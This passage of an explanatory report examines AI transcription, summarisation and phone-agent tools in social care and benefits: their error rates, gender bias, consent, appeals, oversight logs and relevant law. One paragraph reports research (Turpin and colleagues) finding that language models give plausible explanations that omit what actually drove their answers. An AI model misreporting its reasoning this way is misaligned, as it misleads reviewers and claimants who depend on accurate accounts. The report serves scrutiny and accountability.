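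The institute wants the government to extend its own trials to more places, set up a centre to collect the evidence and make councils list the tools in a public register of algorithms. It also asks regulators and councils for guidance on using AI in assessments required by law and in formal proceedings, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The guidance should include clear rules on who is accountable, and people with experience of care would advise on it.

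The British government is also building its own tool, Local Transcribe. MHCLG Digital (2026), the blog of the ministry responsible for English councils, promises continuous automated tests of the tool's accuracy, summary quality and bias. It says an officer will review any AI-written text before it enters a case record. If the government publishes the test results, councils will have the error rates that interviews can't provide.

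### How often the tools get it wrong

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) provides the most useful count, which comes from health care. Ontario's procurement agency approved 20 companies to sell AI note-taking tools to doctors and other health professionals. During selection, it gave every company the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals checked the notes.

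| Error | Approved tools that made it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one appointment | 17 |
| Missed such details in both appointments | 6 |

These figures count tools, not notes. But six tools missed mental health details twice and another 11 missed them once, which gives the number of incomplete notes:

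(6 × 2) + 11 = 23 of 40 notes, or 58 percent

The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports omissions by 30 percent of the tools, but that figure includes only the six that failed both times.

The test used only two recordings, and its results apply to tools available up to summer 2025. Newer tools may well do better. But the companies produced their notes without anyone watching and could have processed the recordings several times, so everyday results may have been worse. The agency gave accuracy only 4 percent of the marks, compared with 30 percent for a company's presence in Ontario, and it set no minimum score, so a company could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

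Speech recognition may also be less accurate for many people who need care. Bruff said academic research had found worse results for people with some accents or speech impediments. Noise in a hospital or a large family makes recordings worse too. A 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, found invented text in 1.4 percent of transcriptions. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. About 38 percent of the affected transcriptions contained something harmful, according to DailyAI's *AI transcription tools generate harmful hallucinations* (2024).

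Fortune (2024) reports that Whisper invented a medication, "hyperactivated antibiotics", and that OpenAI advised against using the tool in "decision-making contexts". A care assessment is such a context. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) points out that speech recognition has since become more accurate. But higher average accuracy does not show that the gap for people with aphasia has closed. In Ontario, companies had to describe how they controlled bias but did not have to provide test results.

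### Same needs, different summaries

An invented suicidal thought may surprise the social worker who reads it. A summary that makes a woman's problems sound slightly milder than they are probably won't. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this problem at the London School of Economics. Social workers at a London council had written descriptions of older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected 617 of these and used an LLM to produce a male and a female version of each, identical in every other way. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths:

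617 descriptions × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

Any consistent difference between the summaries for men and women had to come from the model. The two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both produced some differences. Of the two from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference in tone, themes or choice of words. Summaries by the other, Google's Gemma, differed the most of all.

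| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |

Gemma used only about 5 percent more physical health terms for men overall, but the difference in a single case could be large. It described one 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. For an otherwise identical woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man. Omissions caused most of these differences. Rickman searched all the summaries for invented diagnoses and found only 18.

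Rickman compared texts rather than decisions, so the study does not show that any woman got less care. The descriptions came from one council and were no longer than 500 words, whereas a full care file can cover decades. Rickman also tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the tools councils use today are biased. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers swapped the gender in 50 heart patients' notes and asked GPT-4o for diagnoses. GPT-4o also dates from 2024.

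The method is more useful to councils than the old results. Rickman published the code along with invented case notes, so a council or supplier can repeat the test on a new model before using it. Llama 3 and Gemma came out in the same year and are similar in size, yet only one showed the bias, so a buyer can't judge a model's bias by its age or size.

### Needs that an accurate record can miss

A perfect transcript can still mislead if a person's condition changes from day to day. If the social worker had visited Pauline on one of her two good mornings a week and asked whether she had washed herself, she would truthfully have said yes. A visit on a random day would have a two in seven chance of falling on a good morning.

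The social worker can deal with this by asking how often Pauline can't wash and what happens on her worst days. The tool's template then has to ensure that the answer is kept in the note. Morgan explained that Magic Notes, the tool his council uses, writes differently depending on the template, and that the council gave its maker 10 or 20 good case notes to imitate. A council could use the same process to require a frequency for every task, and have the tool flag any task where none was mentioned. The change is cheap, but the council should check the resulting notes against recordings before relying on it.

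Past neglect can also look like a lack of need. "No care package" might mean that someone is coping, or that nobody has offered them help. Suppose two people each need ten hours of care a week. One receives all ten from the council, while the other is on a waiting list and gets four hours from a neighbour. A formula fitted to paid care hours will put their needs at ten hours and zero. An LLM that summarises their files will have a year of care workers' notes on the first person and almost nothing on the second.

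The help Pauline gets from her daughter creates the same problem, because while it continues, the council has no record of an unmet need for help with washing. A better form would record separately how much help a person needs, who provides it now and which needs nobody meets. The social worker could then see what help Pauline will lose when her daughter moves.

### Consent, recordings and corrections

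In Dumfries and Galloway, people can refuse to let a social worker record a conversation in their home, or ask for the recording to stop partway through. The social worker then uses pen and paper. Morgan said that few had refused, and that those who did were parents or carers. Children may go along with a recording because the adult has more power.

A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that people feel free to refuse. Pauline depends on the social worker for care and may not want to seem difficult. Bruff's interviewees said it was hard to discuss consent properly in a crisis or with someone who had cognitive difficulties. Some would not use the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, and others had met children who disliked being recorded because of past police interviews. Before asking for consent, a social worker should say that refusing will not delay the assessment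 or change its result, and the council should make sure this is true.

People who refuse to be recorded may still have their notes written by AI. When someone objects, some social workers dictate their recollections to the tool in the car afterwards. An LLM then writes the note, with no recording of the conversation to check it against. People should be able to refuse both the recording and the AI-written note.

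Carers put great weight on whether a person checks the AI's work. Jed Meers of the University of York and colleagues asked carers in England to judge an imaginary care assessment. They randomly assigned each carer a version in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. Carers rated the checked AI version above handwritten notes for transparency but below them for privacy and for treating the claimant as a person, Meers told the CELCIS webinar. The experiment measured what seemed fair to carers and did not test whether checking finds errors. Many might be less reassured if they knew that a check could take two minutes.

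Pauline can check the summary better than anyone else, because she knows what she said and how she manages at home. UK data protection law lets her see her records and ask the council to correct mistakes, but she would first have to suspect a mistake. The social worker could instead read the main points aloud before leaving, so that Pauline could immediately correct an error such as "can wash herself", and send her a copy in large print.

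If Pauline disputes the transcript later, the recording is the best evidence. Dumfries and Galloway has its recordings deleted within 90 days, and can ask for deletion as soon as the note is finished. There are good privacy reasons to delete them. At an Ontario hospital in 2024, an unapproved AI tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. But if Pauline's decision letter arrives four months after the visit, the recording will already be gone. The council could keep it until her deadline to challenge the decision has passed, limit who can hear it and delete it sooner if she asks.

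A reviewer also needs to know that AI wrote the record. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants councils to make such records clearly identifiable, according to CASCAIDr. Morgan wants managers to make sure records don't look as if AI produced them, because a child's file should be personal. Both aims are reasonable, but better-written AI text is harder to recognise, so it needs a label more. Bruff said it was unclear how much weight a court should give these records, or who is accountable if an AI error leads to a wrong decision.

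Someone with dementia may be unable to check a summary even if the social worker reads it aloud. An advocate or relative who attended the assessment could check it for them. Idaho now pays for a trained helper when someone appeals, but an advocate at the assessment could correct a mistake before it affected the person's care.

### Social Security's phone agent

People who phone SSA's national line may first have to deal with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, which the agency introduced in April 2025. Automated services handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 300,000 the year before, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Over the year, that was about half of the 68 million callers the agency counted as served.

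This is an improvement for simple questions. Someone who wants to check the status of a claim can get an answer at midnight, and staff have more time for people with harder problems. The inspector general found that phone service had improved overall and that the agency's published figures were accurate. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* reports SSA's claim that callers waited an average of 5.6 minutes in fiscal year 2026, down from 28 minutes in 2024.

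However, that average leaves out a lot of waiting. When callers accept the first offer of a callback, SSA counts their wait as zero. In September 2025 the reported average was about 7 minutes. People who stayed on the line waited about 19 minutes, and those who chose a callback waited about 62. If 37 percent stayed on the line, these figures fit together:

reported average = (0.37 × 19) + (0.63 × 0) = 7 minutes

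average including callbacks = (0.37 × 19) + (0.63 × 62) = 46 minutes

Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold, so the 46-minute average overstates the burden. But the average excludes about 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 that ended without service, for example because the caller gave up or missed the callback. Some of these callers may have tried again and got through. If others never made a claim, the lower number of claims could be mistaken for a lower need for benefits.

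SSA knows little about how well the chatbot serves people who speak only to it. Its post-call survey, in which 87 percent of respondents said SSA had resolved their issue at the first attempt, was open only to callers who had spoken to an employee. Others can leave comments on the agency's website, but that is little use to people who phoned because they can't get online.

According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, John McGing, a former Social Security Administration employee, called the agency on his son's behalf to ask how to avoid overpayments that it might later reclaim. The chatbot kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked, and pressing keys did nothing, until it seemed to malfunction and put him through to a person. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on a similar chatbot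 but wanted to clean up the policy information behind it before launch.

Disabled callers may find the system harder to use than McGing did. Katie Savin of California State University, Sacramento, and two colleagues interviewed 52 lawyers and other specialists who help people claim disability benefits. The researchers reported that callers must tell the AI why they are phoning before they can reach staff, and that it often misunderstands them. They said this could be especially difficult for people with cognitive, psychiatric or communication disabilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026). Like the British interviews, these describe how a system fails without measuring how often it does.

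The specialists also praised some changes, including callbacks and online notices. SSA called the report "biased" and pointed to faster decisions and a smaller backlog. Those gains help people whose claims reach the agency, but they don't address the complaint that some people can't get through.

Callers most need a quick way to reach a person. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, suggests saying "agent", but a letter from the Senate Finance Committee cites a recording of a caller who repeatedly asked for a live agent without success. Someone with impaired speech may be unable to say the word clearly enough. Callers should therefore also be able to reach a person by pressing a key, and the system should transfer them after two failed attempts to interpret what they say.

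This would take staff time, but perhaps less than the agency fears. If a tenth of the callers now served by automation asked for a person, staff would have 290,000 more calls to answer each month. About 4,000 employees answered the line in June 2025, so each would take three or four more calls a working day. English councils can decide this before they introduce similar tools. When the University of Warwick asked Wolverhampton about its plans, the council was preparing a chatbot for online enquiries, but council staff still answered every phone call.

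No single format suits everyone. Senator Elizabeth Warren told KFF Health News that the phone tool had made it nearly impossible to get help through a sign language interpreter or translator. SSA's online accounts require an email address and an identity check that uses facial recognition. A lawyer in San Francisco said most of their clients couldn't pass the check. Some representatives spend hours setting up email addresses for clients who rarely use the internet. Savin and colleagues recommend that SSA never make an essential service available only online, and that it offer alternatives to the AI phone system.

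Tests with disabled people could find many of these problems before launch, as long as the agency reports their results separately. Suppose 100,000 people call, of whom 5,000 have impaired speech. An AI agent misunderstands 4 percent of the other callers and 40 percent of those 5,000:

| Callers | Number | Misunderstood | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With impaired speech | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
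| Everyone else | 95,000 | 3,800 | 4% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,800 | 5.8% |

An agency that looked only at the total might decide the agent was ready. A pilot with 200 randomly chosen callers would include about ten people with impaired speech, too few to measure their failure rate reliably. The agency would have to recruit many more of them and decide in advance what failure rate would stop the launch. According to the senators' letter, SSA introduced its chatbot after limited pilot testing and without consulting key groups.

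## What makes an appeal able to correct an automated decision?

An appeal can correct an automated decision only if it can address the source of the error, which may be an answer on a form, a rule, a line of code or a sentence in an AI-written summary. Most people who get a decision have a right to appeal, but in Arkansas and Idaho appeals corrected few of the formulas' errors. People who can't get past Social Security's phone agent may never make a claim, so they have no decision to appeal.

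### Seven conditions

An appeal works best when the person affected:

- learns of the decision
- gets specific reasons for it
- can see the inputs and the rules
- can bring evidence from outside the system
- keeps the old level of help in the meantime
- has help with the appeal
- reaches a reviewer who can replace the result

Meeting some of these conditions may achieve little without the others. A full explanation is not much use to someone whose reviewer must apply the same formula. Suppose each condition holds for 90 percent of the people who received a wrong decision, independently of the others:

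0.9⁷ = 0.48

Fewer than half of those people would have everything on the list, although each safeguard looks good on its own.

The table compares Arkansas in 2016, Idaho just before the court's 2016 ruling, Australian aged care in late 2026 and the NDIS method planned for April 2027.

| Condition | Arkansas | Idaho | Aged care | NDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the notice need not mention a computer |
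| Specific reasons | Not at first | No | Unclear how answers lead to results | Not yet settled |
| Inputs and rules | Answers, but no usable account of the formula | Only after a lawsuit | Partly, since October 2026 | Assessment report, with details of the calculation promised |
| Outside evidence | Can dispute answers | Can't use the scoring booklet at a hearing | Can dispute answers | Can support a request for a new assessment |
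| Keeps old help | Yes, after a prompt appeal | Yes, by court order | Minister says budgets can't fall | Only until the NDIA approves the new plan |
| Help with the appeal | Legal Aid, for some | None arranged by the state | Advocates and registered supporters | Advocates, where available |
| Reviewer can replace the result | Can reverse a cut, but can't see software errors | Not at a hearing | Can correct answers, but apparently not the formula | Probably not |

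A letter announcing a decision may not give people enough information to challenge it. Brennan and colleagues note that the Australian Taxation Office sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts without explaining how the debts had arisen, and that it later apologised. According to the ACLU of Idaho, Judge Dale wrote that withholding Idaho's assessment manual even during an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process".

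Some of the obstacles in Australian aged care have been practical. Geoff Rowe, who runs an advocacy organisation for older and disabled people, said that until recently people seeking a review had to write to a single office in South Australia within 28 days, and advocates could not write for them (Aged Care Insite's *Minister defends new aged care tool amid rising concerns*). The government's current form keeps the 28-day limit but accepts requests from registered supporters (My Aged Care's *Request for an Internal Review of a Decision Form*). Reviews were also slow at first. By 23 January 2026, 414 people had requested one and the department had resolved two, according to a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party (*Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*).

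An appeal cannot correct some losses. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said "you can't go backwards" once the government has set a budget level. When an interviewer described a man whose weekly support had dropped from 14 hours to 9.5, Rae blamed changes in providers' prices. Prices would have to rise 47 percent for the same budget to buy that few hours (14 ÷ 9.5 = 1.47). If Rae was right, a review of the man's funding level could not have restored his hours, because the level had not changed.

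Reviewers can also have less power in practice than they do formally. An internal reviewer in aged care can uphold a decision, change it or make a new one, and the person can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Guide to Aged Care Law*). But the algorithm apparently still sets the level after the reviewer has corrected the answers. The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which critics called a workaround because assessors still can't overrule the result (The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*).

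### What appeal rates can show

Rae defended the aged care tool by pointing out that less than half a percent of 180,000 assessments had led to a request for review. But the record of other programmes suggests that people who get a wrong result don't usually notice and appeal, so the low rate offers little reassurance.

| Programme | Appeals | Results | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | 196, when about 4,000 people had lost hours | Nine wins at that point | Wrong software version affected about 1,500 to 1,700 people, by Fries's estimate |
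| Robodebt | 545 tribunal rulings on averaging, among about 433,000 people | 431 went against averaging | The method was unlawful for everyone |
| Aged care | 834 requests by March 2026 | By June, reviewers had changed 132 of the 224 results they decided on the merits | Nobody has measured the error rate |
| NDIS | About 84,000 requests for internal review in 2023 and 2024 | Reviewers confirmed half of the decisions | Nobody has measured the error rate |

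Arkansas offers the best test, because a trial later exposed errors that the appeals had missed. About 5 percent of the people who lost hours had appealed and about 0.2 percent had won (the two counts come from slightly different dates), so the software would have seemed nearly free of errors to anyone who judged it by its appeals.

The share of appeals that succeed is no better a measure. West Virginia's agency won every fair hearing in a year when it was using a secret algorithm that a federal judge later blocked. In the NDIS, reviewers confirmed 36 percent of decisions in the second quarter of 2024 and 57 percent in the fourth, according to figures released through Right to Know, a freedom-of-information website. A change in the mix of cases or in the reviewers' approach may explain the rise, since the original decisions probably didn't become that much more accurate in six months.

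People have many reasons not to appeal. Rowe described older Australians as "the grateful generation" and said that many had accepted a result they were unhappy with. Others can't tell that anything is wrong. A pensioner who is a few dollars short each fortnight, for example, may never notice. And nobody has a reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour. Brennan and colleagues report that Australia's audit office estimated that the government underpaid age pensioners by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024.

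Appeal rates may now rise because people can use LLMs to write appeals, even if decisions are no less accurate. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that LLMs have sharply increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. A chatbot can help someone with a strong case who could never have written an appeal alone, but it can also produce long, weak appeals. If tribunals don't get more staff, strong and weak appeals will both take longer.

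### Hearings, quality checks and human oversight

Legal scholars disagree about how much hearings can do. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation undermines them, because people get too little information to make their case and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. In her view, the *Mathews* test also works badly, because a judge deciding one appeal sees the full cost of examining the system but little of the benefit, which is spread across every case the system got wrong.

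Citron also warned that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public and the courts can't review. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron proposed an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which someone looks for errors instead of waiting for two sides to argue about them. This would have suited Arkansas, where the hearings depended on claimants to find a fault that only an expert could see. But an agency that investigates itself may not look hard. Idaho's officials always meant to test their formula but never did, so an outside body needs the power to run the tests.

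Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied Social Security disability claims, had already questioned the reliance on appeals in the 1970s. Appeals correct only the cases that people bring. Mashaw argued that an agency should also manage quality directly, which means regularly checking decisions, tracing the errors to their causes and changing its training or procedures. A random sample need not be large. If experts decide 400 cases again and find 40 wrong, the estimated error rate is 10 percent, with a margin of about three points either way:

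1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.03

The main weakness of quality assurance is that it finds only the errors the agency chooses to measure. The penalties for SNAP errors, for example, do not cover wrongful denials.

Reviewing a sample also doesn't correct decisions for the people outside it. If 10 percent of 180,000 assessments were wrong, 18,000 people would have the wrong level, and the sample would contain about 40 of them. The agency would have to find the rest. This is easier when a formula made the decisions than when people did, because the agency can run the corrected software on everyone's stored answers. Arkansas could have done this for the people who had not appealed.

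Many governments rely on a simpler safeguard than appeals, requiring an official to approve the computer's result. Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that if people can't oversee algorithms as lawmakers expect, requiring oversight can make matters worse by reducing scrutiny of a poor tool without fixing it. The agency can hold the official responsible, who can then blame the computer. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that a tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

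The evidence partly supports this argument. Staff involvement did not make Michigan's fraud findings reliable, and wrong suggestions misled caseworkers in Los Angeles. But when Idaho let people review the budgets its software produced, the reviewers raised most of those they examined. This shows that reviewers with real power change results, but not that they always improve them. Demanding proof before use can also do harm if the existing process is worse than the new tool, so a fair test would compare the two.

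abilityNEWS, a disability newsletter, suggests a practical way to recognise real oversight. It asks whether the official could have reached a different conclusion, had the information, authority and time to do so, and left a record of having considered it. The official who approves an aged care level lacks the authority. A Social Security judge with an AI-written draft will have the authority but may not have the time.

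### What is harder with an LLM

Suppose Social Security denies Carl's disability claim after an examiner reads an AI-written summary of his file. The summary leaves out his only psychiatric report, which is on page 640. He appeals, and the reviewer wants to know what went wrong.

With a formula, the reviewer can enter the same answers and get the same result. An LLM can write a different summary each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. The company that supplies it may also have updated it since. If the model omits the report in one run out of ten, the reviewer who tries it once will probably get a good summary and conclude that the tool works. Twenty runs would give an 88 percent chance of seeing the omission at least once:

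1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The reviewer could ask the model why it left the report out, but the answer may be plausible and still wrong. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always the first one. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but gave other reasons for the choice. If an agency put such an explanation in a notice, Carl would have a specific reason to contest, but that reason might have had no effect on the decision about his claim.

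The summary's influence on the examiner may also go unrecorded. The examiner signs a decision in their own words, and nothing in the file shows that they never opened page 640. Researchers in Colorado knew how often adjudicators had used the AI's drafts unchanged only because they had kept the drafts. Most agencies would not know this unless they chose to record it.

### What a log must hold

An agency can make these problems much easier to investigate by keeping a log for each case in which staff use an LLM.

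| Item in the log | What it tells a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the tool has changed since the decision |
| Prompt, including any standing instructions | Whether the agency's instructions steered the answer |
| Sources, with dates and page numbers | Whether the tool received page 640, or relied on an outdated rule |
| Draft, exactly as the official saw it | What the tool got wrong or left out |
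| Edits and final text, with times | What the official changed, and how long they had the draft open |

In Carl's case, the log would show which of two faults occurred. If page 640 is missing from the list of sources, the software never passed the report to the model; otherwise, the model received the report but left it out. Either way, the agency could search the logs for other claimants with the same problem. Both checks require logs that record more than the final decision.

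The agency has to keep the log for as long as someone can appeal. Six months would be too short at Social Security, where the average reconsideration alone has taken longer than that. Claimants also need to know that the log exists and be able to get a copy. It would contain health records, so the agency should limit who else can see it. Some staff may fear that managers will use the editing times to push them to work faster, which would defeat the log's purpose.

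Even a complete log can't show how much a summary influenced an official, who may follow it without copying a word. An agency could measure this influence by withholding the summary in a small random share of cases and comparing the decisions. If examiners without summaries approved more claims like Carl's, the agency would know to look for missing evidence.

### What the law requires

| Rule | When it covers a benefit decision | Status in December 2026 |
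|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A public body uses AI to assess eligibility, or to grant, cut or reclaim a benefit | Duties originally due in August 2026, with a proposed delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | In force |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
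| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI output as a principal basis for a significant decision | Issued in April 2025 |
| Australian privacy law | A program makes a significant decision or substantially helps to make it | Begins on 10 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duties. It classes these benefit systems as high-risk, so agencies must assign trained people to oversee them, keep the systems' logs for at least six months and tell people when they use such a system. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, so claimants may have to wait for them.

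The Act might not cover some of the tools used in this field. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which probably excludes a case-mix grouping like the one in Arkansas, even if the formula decides everything. The Act also exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, unless they profile people. An agency might argue that an LLM's summary of a claimant's file is preparatory, even if it strongly influences the official who reads it.

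The GDPR's Article 22 applies to simple formulas as well. It prohibits fully automated decisions by default, but allows them if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. In December 2023, the EU's highest court made the article harder to avoid in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that a computer-generated score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it when deciding. Under that reasoning, Joan's aged care level could well count as an automated decision, because the official has to adopt it.

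In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the same court ruled that people have a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of an automated decision. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a complex description of the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Idaho's claimants had no such procedure when officials first refused to show them the budget formula.

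The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's general ban on fully automated decisions with a rule that allows them with safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). An organisation must tell people about the automation, let them make their case, offer meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the decision (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data (Wiggin, *Automated decision making*). Since nearly every disability claim includes health data, the change matters less for these claims than for decisions based on income alone.

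None of these safeguards applies if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so they would not cover Pauline's care assessment merely because AI wrote the notes. Their coverage therefore depends on how much an official must do to count as meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, consulted on draft guidance in spring 2026. It must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which was expected later that year, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

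In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train staff and give people access to human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and can grant waivers. The memorandum covers Social Security and the VA but not the states that run Medicaid home care, and claimants can't sue to enforce it. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so it is arguable whether an LLM that only summarises evidence qualifies. The constitutional right to adequate notice and a hearing applies regardless of how the agency used AI.

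Australia's new duty covers more tools but requires much less. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of personal information that programs use in significant decisions and the types of decisions involved (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). The duty can apply to AI-assisted work even when a person makes the final decision (HopgoodGanim Lawyers, *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*), so it could cover an LLM that the British safeguards don't. But Nadia would learn from the NDIA's privacy policy only that the agency uses such programs, not how one arrived at her budget.

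Broader Australian rules are still at the planning stage. The government consulted on a framework for automated decisions from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary in August 2025 (Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025)). In July 2026 it again listed the framework as something to develop. Meanwhile, Parliament has kept authorising automation one law at a time. Brennan and colleagues cite a count of 46 provisions authorising automation by 2024, many with no safeguards.

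Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 to set one standard across the federal government. It would require human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). It would also require risk assessments and meaningful explanations, create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to a summary by the parliamentary tracking site OPAX. The site lists no stage after the bill's introduction, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support.
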